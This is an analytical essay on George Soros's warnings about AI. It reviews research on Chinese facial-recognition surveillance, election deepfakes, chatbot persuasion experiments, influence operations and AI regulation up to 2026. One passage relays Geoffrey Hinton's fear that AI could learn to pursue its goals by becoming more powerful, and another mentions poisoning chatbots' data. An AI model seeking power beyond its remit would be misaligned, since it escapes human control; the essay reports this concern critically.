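On 31 January 2022, days before the Beijing Winter Olympics, Soros spoke at an online event of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. In *George Soros on China* (Soros, 2022), he conceded that AI is morally neutral in theory and can serve good or bad ends. "But in practice, its effect is asymmetric," he said, because AI is particularly good at producing instruments of control. He repeated the point at Davos on 24 May. He did not mention social credit in either speech, but referred instead to the collection of personal data for surveillance.

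Covid-19 gave Soros a new reason for concern because it had made people accept the use of personal data for public control. At Davos, he admitted that the tools were useful against the virus. His concern proved justified the following month, when officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes on bank customers' phones red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings. A red code barred them from public places.

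Yet in both speeches Soros said Xi was "bound to fail", which seems to undo the warning. Xi ought to benefit from AI, Soros argued, because he collected personal data more aggressively than any other ruler in history. But he ruled by intimidation, and nobody dared to tell him what he did not want to hear. Soros blamed this for the policy of locking down whole cities to eliminate Covid and, at Davos, also for Xi's support for Putin's invasion of Ukraine.

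Soros could have reconciled the two halves with a distinction he had long drawn in his philosophy, between understanding the world and manipulating it. AI may help a ruler manipulate people without helping him understand anything, so Xi could control his subjects and still misjudge a virus. This explanation works if "fail" means that Xi's policies turn out badly. If it means that he loses power, the contradiction returns, because instruments of control exist to keep a ruler in office despite his mistakes.

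At a Hoover Institution event in January 2022, Soros said that Xi Jinping's elevation to ruler for life "may never occur", although the institution wrote in its own account of the event that Xi was expected to win a third term. In May, Soros repeated that Xi might not get it, and said that even if he did, the Politburo might not let him choose its next members. Xi won his third term as party leader that October and filled the top posts with allies. Soros had also said that Xi would never reverse the Covid policy because he could not admit a mistake, but the government dropped most of it in December, after protests in several cities. Soros was more accurate about the property market. He had stressed the troubles of the developer Evergrande, which a Hong Kong court ordered into liquidation in January 2024.

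*Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) compares Soros's Hoover speech with a passage by the political thinker Hannah Arendt. Arendt held that violence cannot in the end prevail over power, by which she meant people acting together, since even a tyrant needs others to carry out his orders. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely". Soros worried about machines that watch citizens and did not discuss Arendt's concern that machines could replace the soldiers who might refuse to shoot those citizens.

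### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI helps a closed society control its people comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also matched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They used these data to test whether unrest led the police to buy the technology, and whether the technology then reduced unrest.

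To answer the first question, the economists compared each prefecture, a unit roughly the size of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the standard deviations they report, that is roughly 18 more incidents followed by 0.7 more contracts. Something else, such as an economic slump, could have caused both, so they repeated the test using only unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

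The second question is harder, because places with a lot of unrest also buy a lot of AI. A simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protest. So the economists looked at how strongly places reacted to weather that usually brings people out:

unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (weather) + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls

Here b is the effect of such weather where the police own an average amount of AI, and c is the change in that effect for each additional standard deviation of AI. The estimates are 0.918 for b and −0.227 for c, so one standard deviation more AI lowers the effect from 0.918 to 0.691, or about a quarter. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no clear difference, which suggests that the result is not due only to some places being richer or better run.

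This estimate is less certain than the one for purchases. In the simplest version, c is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level once the economists control for population. The incidents come from news reports, and a city that is good at surveillance may also be good at censoring such reports. But the economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably do not treat alike, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

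Police departments that bought the technology later hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This means the state needs fewer people on the street, though it falls far short of Arendt's robot soldiers.

The study also found that within two years of a first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Much of the gain was in commercial software, and the company's chance of starting to export tripled. Repression therefore seems to have increased innovation in this industry, which fits Soros's 2019 view of Chinese companies but not his 2021 view. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) treats the overall outcome as a trade-off, in which state surveillance supplies data for AI research while censorship and control discourage creativity.

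Beraja and colleagues provide evidence for the first half of the asymmetry claim, that AI helps repressive rulers. They did not study any democracy, so they cannot show that AI helps open societies less. They also do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### What people do not post

In *Spirals of Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) directly challenged the idea that AI favours dictators. They argued that AI "can seriously undermine autocratic regimes by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*). They were disputing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI would make concentrating information in one place an advantage for dictatorships rather than a handicap.

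Farrell (2023) argued in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that officials whose careers depend on good figures will report them whether or not they are true, and that an algorithm trained on those figures learns the same falsehoods. Democracies also have biased algorithms, but critics there can expose the errors before they compound. Soros made a similar point about Xi's frightened subordinates. Farrell added that AI does not solve the problem, because those subordinates also supply the data.

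Farrell called the Foreign Affairs essay a set of plausibility claims, and pointed to a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model had learned from people who already censored themselves, so it was poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis. Adding more posts of the same kind to its training data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter did.

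A censor in a closed society therefore depends partly on open societies to learn what its own people think. Large language models may have since weakened this limit, because they learn from enormous amounts of text written without a Chinese censor in mind. A commenter on Farrell's post raised a different doubt, arguing that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without ever needing especially good data on public opinion. A government can adopt terrible policies because of poor information and still stay in power.

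The effect of AI also depends on the task it performs. A model that predicts discontent depends on people's honesty, while a camera that matches a face to an identity card does not. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition and Yang studied prediction, so their findings are compatible. Together they suggest that AI improves a closed society's ability to catch people more than its ability to understand them.

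### Surveillance in open societies

Soros assumed that open societies would hold back from instruments of control. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six systems from six countries, including the Xinjiang police platform, Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and Slimme Check, a Dutch system for screening welfare applications. They found many of the same features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of other agencies' data, gaps in regulation, and human overseers who did not follow the rules. They had expected these features to differ sharply between the two.

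Comparing the six cases with the Xinjiang platform undercuts Soros's picture of free countries that worry about these tools while closed ones use them. The comparison fits better with the other danger he left unexplored, that open societies might build the tools themselves. But the cases were chosen partly because they were well documented in English, so they cannot show how common such abuses are, and a system that shares a feature with the Xinjiang platform is not necessarily as harmful.

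Open societies can correct their mistakes more easily, an advantage Popper would have recognised. Amsterdam tested Slimme Check in a pilot, found that it was biased and abandoned it, while people in Xinjiang had no way to make the police do the same with their own systems.

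## Generative AI, elections and regulation, from 2023

In his Munich speech of 16 February 2023, Soros did not mention AI and said that civilisation was "in danger of collapsing because of the inexorable advance of climate change". A month later, in an article updating his Munich predictions, he still called climate change the world's biggest problem. But on 6 June, in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, Soros (2023) ranked AI first among the world's troubles, ahead of climate change and the war in Ukraine.

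A polycrisis is a set of crises that happen at once and make one another worse. Soros listed his three crises in order of importance but did not explain how AI makes the other two worse.

### Hinton and the sorcerer's apprentice

Soros wrote that ChatGPT had "shocked the world" when it came out in November 2022. ChatGPT was already famous when he spoke in Munich, so it cannot by itself explain his change of mind. The newer influence was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years and to learn that it could achieve its goals better by becoming more powerful. This made "a big impression" on Soros and reminded him of Goethe's poem about an apprentice who orders a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop and floods the house.

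But Hinton's fear does not support Soros's conclusion. A machine that nobody can control threatens Xi Jinping as much as any elected government, while the instruments of control that Soros had warned about since 2019 are dangerous because rulers control them well. Soros wrote both that nobody could predict where AI would take us and that "we can be sure of one thing", which was that AI helps closed societies and is a mortal threat to open ones. His reason was again surveillance, which does not explain the threat to open societies.

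He also claimed that AI "has absolutely nothing to do with reality". He said this destroyed his old distinction between changing the world and understanding it, which had helped him tell right from wrong. He argued that AI creates its own reality and that people dismiss its mismatches with the real world as hallucinations. Taken literally, his claim about reality contradicts his point about surveillance, since facial recognition is useful to the police only if it usually identifies people correctly. Language models also learn from what people have written about the world, so they have an indirect, unreliable connection with it. It would have been easier to defend the weaker claim that readers cannot tell from a fluent answer whether anyone has checked it.

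In 2018 Soros had put his hopes in European regulators, and in 2019 he had wanted a crackdown on Huawei, but in this essay he did not know how AI could be stopped. On its use in elections he wrote, "I don't have the answer". He does not seem to have returned to the subject. As of July 2026, the *Essays* list on his website had nothing later than this essay.

### The elections of 2024

Soros wrote that AI would "undoubtedly play an important role" in the 2024 American election and in the British one he expected the same year, and that the role was unlikely to be anything but dangerous. He had in mind disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, sound or video of things that did not happen.

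In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections around the world that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the content in each deceptive case would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-made content in misinformation about the American election.

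Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake satisfies them as well as a polished one. Someone who makes more fakes still has to get people to see them, and AI does not make that cheaper.

The database contains only what journalists noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everybody. The cost estimates are also per item, and a few hundred dollars per video becomes a large sum for ten thousand videos. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar result by following individual campaigns. Its researchers identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to Europarabct. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt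 the year of elections* noted that they found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount.

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-generated material had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024, and that most people who saw it already agreed with it. But he did find other harms. People made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, some of whom said it had made them feel sick, and he feared that more of it would deter women from standing. A parliamentary candidate received abuse after his edited-looking profile picture started a false rumour that he was not a real person. Stockwell said exaggerated talk about AI helped such rumours spread, and warned that too much of it could damage confidence in elections. Soros did not consider that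 a warning like his might contribute to this damage.

On this evidence, AI was a danger to particular people in 2024, but it did not play the important role Soros was sure it would play in the elections.

### Chatbots as persuaders

Most of the 2024 evidence concerned images, recordings and videos. A chatbot can also argue with a voter and answer her objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured the result as a difference between groups:

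effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement in a control group

A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of those conversations remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

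Two of the results bear on Soros's older arguments. He had feared those who hold the most data about people, but giving the models personal information increased their persuasiveness by only 0.43 points on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This resembles Soros's objection to Popper's account of politics, that deception can work better than honesty. The match is not exact, because the models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and the results do not establish that the false ones were what persuaded them.

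The researchers also tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. It drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So regulating only the largest companies will not control this technique.

These were paid volunteers who talked to the models for nine minutes on average, and most voters would not give a political chatbot that much time. The studies also measured changes on a rating scale, which are easier to produce than changes in votes. Later experiments have weakened the second objection. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour in tests that included real petitions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*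 (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled people. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost does not apply to this use of AI, because hiring people to hold nine-minute conversations with a million voters would cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

### The operations of October and the midterms of November 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two foreign operations. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, almost 100 of which they placed in small and medium-sized outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked, and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the Russian operation's claims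 spread widely enough for officials to deny them, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

These are the malicious actors Soros expected, working for the kind of state he had in mind. Their results also support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distribution matters. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, and their articles got further because real editors published them. OpenAI can describe only the operations it caught, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them.

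In the 2026 American midterms, most of the AI content that researchers counted came from the campaigns and their allies. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for AI ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and checking the ads it already monitored for AI visuals. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. By October the total was 220 ads and $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The final figure was $187 million, and 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). These figures cover what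 campaigns paid to promote ads containing AI material, not what they paid for the AI, and the project considers its count too low. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

Political strategists had thought the ads were effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026). After the vote, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, found little sign that they were. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. Because an election is not a controlled experiment, we can't tell whether Republicans would have lost by more without the ads. But the result does rule out the idea that AI ads give a decisive advantage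 to whoever buys the most of them.

Many of the ads mocked an opponent with little attempt to fool anyone. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), political consultants, influencers and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because deception could get them sued or damage their reputations. These risks do not deter people who hide their identities, such as an Iranian operative with seven false names.

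Voters have begun to consult AI themselves. In a survey cited by Xinhua, one in five planned to use it to research a race on their ballot. Political groups on both sides now study how to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, had already listed attacks on the data behind chatbots among the new threats to elections. If voters get their information from chatbots, Soros's 2018 complaint about companies that control attention may apply to AI developers better than his 2023 warning about deepfakes does.

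The economist Michael Strain was more hopeful. Ten days after Soros's essay, he argued in Diplomatic Courier's *The Inflated Sum of AI Fears* that technology can also authenticate images and video, and that the prospect of profit would keep such tools reliable. He added that AI tutors might strengthen democracy by educating voters. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found support for both men. The chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. Specialised detectors may do better, but chatbots are the tools most voters have available.

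### Rules for one side or for both

Soros agreed with the experts who wanted to regulate AI but thought that national rules would fail. Anyone who evaded them would gain an unfair advantage, so the rules had to be enforceable everywhere. He called global regulation "unattainable" because open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why.

Open societies do have some enforceable rules on AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, where governments may be most tempted to spy on their people.

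American AI law comes mostly from the states. California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws address accidents and misuse more than surveillance. At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertising, but no federal rule does, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, and PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico months before that period.

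The United States and China have only held talks on AI. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement on military decisions (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms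 sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

More than three years on, Soros is right that nobody has written binding global rules, but his explanation is less convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as opposed as today's rivals, yet they signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons because both feared a war and each could count the other's missiles by satellite. Washington and Beijing may likewise find an agreement on AI accidents or weapons worthwhile, if they can find a way to verify it. Soros's pessimism does seem justified about surveillance, because a ruler who wants to watch his subjects has nothing to gain from a treaty against it.

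Soros weakened his own argument at the end of the essay, where he hoped that a Russian defeat would help Biden and Xi lower tensions. He thought lower tensions might free world leaders to deal with climate change, but did not ask whether they might also make rules for AI possible.

Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* set Soros's view beside those of several other contributors, most of whom were not replying to him. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, writing with Sylvia Barmack, came closest to answering him. They agreed that authoritarian governments were unlikely to cooperate, but wanted democracies to play "economic hardball" by keeping out any product that lacked safeguards against surveillance. The EU already does something similar by requiring foreign companies to follow the AI Act to sell in Europe. But a company can sell a camera with safeguards in Paris and one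 without them to the police in Xinjiang. To have an effect there, democracies would have to shut out the company as well as the product, and accept the economic cost.

The other contributors disagreed more with his pessimism than with his politics. Jim O'Neill, formerly of Goldman Sachs, thought AI might raise productivity just as ageing populations needed it. The economist Mariana Mazzucato and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO thought governments should both limit AI's harms and steer it towards the common good.

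Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had much the same fears as Soros and did propose a response. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) called for a group of democracies to fund independent, non-profit laboratories that would build safe AI to defend against dangerous AI. This would not need the consent of any closed society. Bengio also warned, as Soros did not, that strict licensing could leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a few laboratories and so concentrate power within the democracies it was meant to protect.

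### What the foundations fund

Soros's foundations never adopted his fatalism about AI. Within weeks of the essay, their president, Mark Malloch-Brown, gave British defence students a lecture on the polycrisis that mentioned AI only briefly, mainly for its effect on jobs. In *The Return of Conflict, the Retreat of Democracy*, Malloch-Brown compared autocracies to porcelain, shiny but brittle, and said that believers in open societies "cannot succumb to fatalism".

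The foundations had supported digital rights groups for years, and in 2020 they helped found the European AI Fund, now the European AI and Society Fund. It gives grants to groups that try to influence how Europe uses and regulates AI.

In November 2023 the Open Society Foundations joined nine other American philanthropies, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, in an initiative on AI in the public interest. Together the ten had $200 million invested in the field. The foundations' announcement, *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, lists five areas they planned to fund: democratic rights, innovation in the public interest, workers' power, the accountability of AI companies, and international norms and rules. Five months earlier, Soros had called such international rules unattainable. Laleh Ispahani, who ran the foundations' American programme, said that harm could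 still be limited "if we act now". Her examples of harm included risk scores that keep people in prison needlessly, which are a means of control within an open society.

By then the foundations were shrinking. On 30 June 2023 they had announced that they would cut at least 40 per cent of their staff (Mollman, 2023, *George Soros says A.I. threatens democracies and helps authoritarians*). That summer they told staff that they would end much of their work in the European Union, where the strongest AI law was taking shape and where groups such as European Digital Rights had relied on their money.

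The American government later put pressure on Soros for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2025 Trump called for racketeering charges against Soros and his son Alex, accusing them of supporting violent protests. The next month a senior Justice Department official told federal prosecutors to draw up plans for investigating the Open Society Foundations, which denied funding violence and called the accusations politically motivated. The threat may have made AI grants harder to give or accept, but it does not rebut Soros's warnings about the technology. In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million. Several of Open Society's partners from 2023 took part, but Open Society did not.
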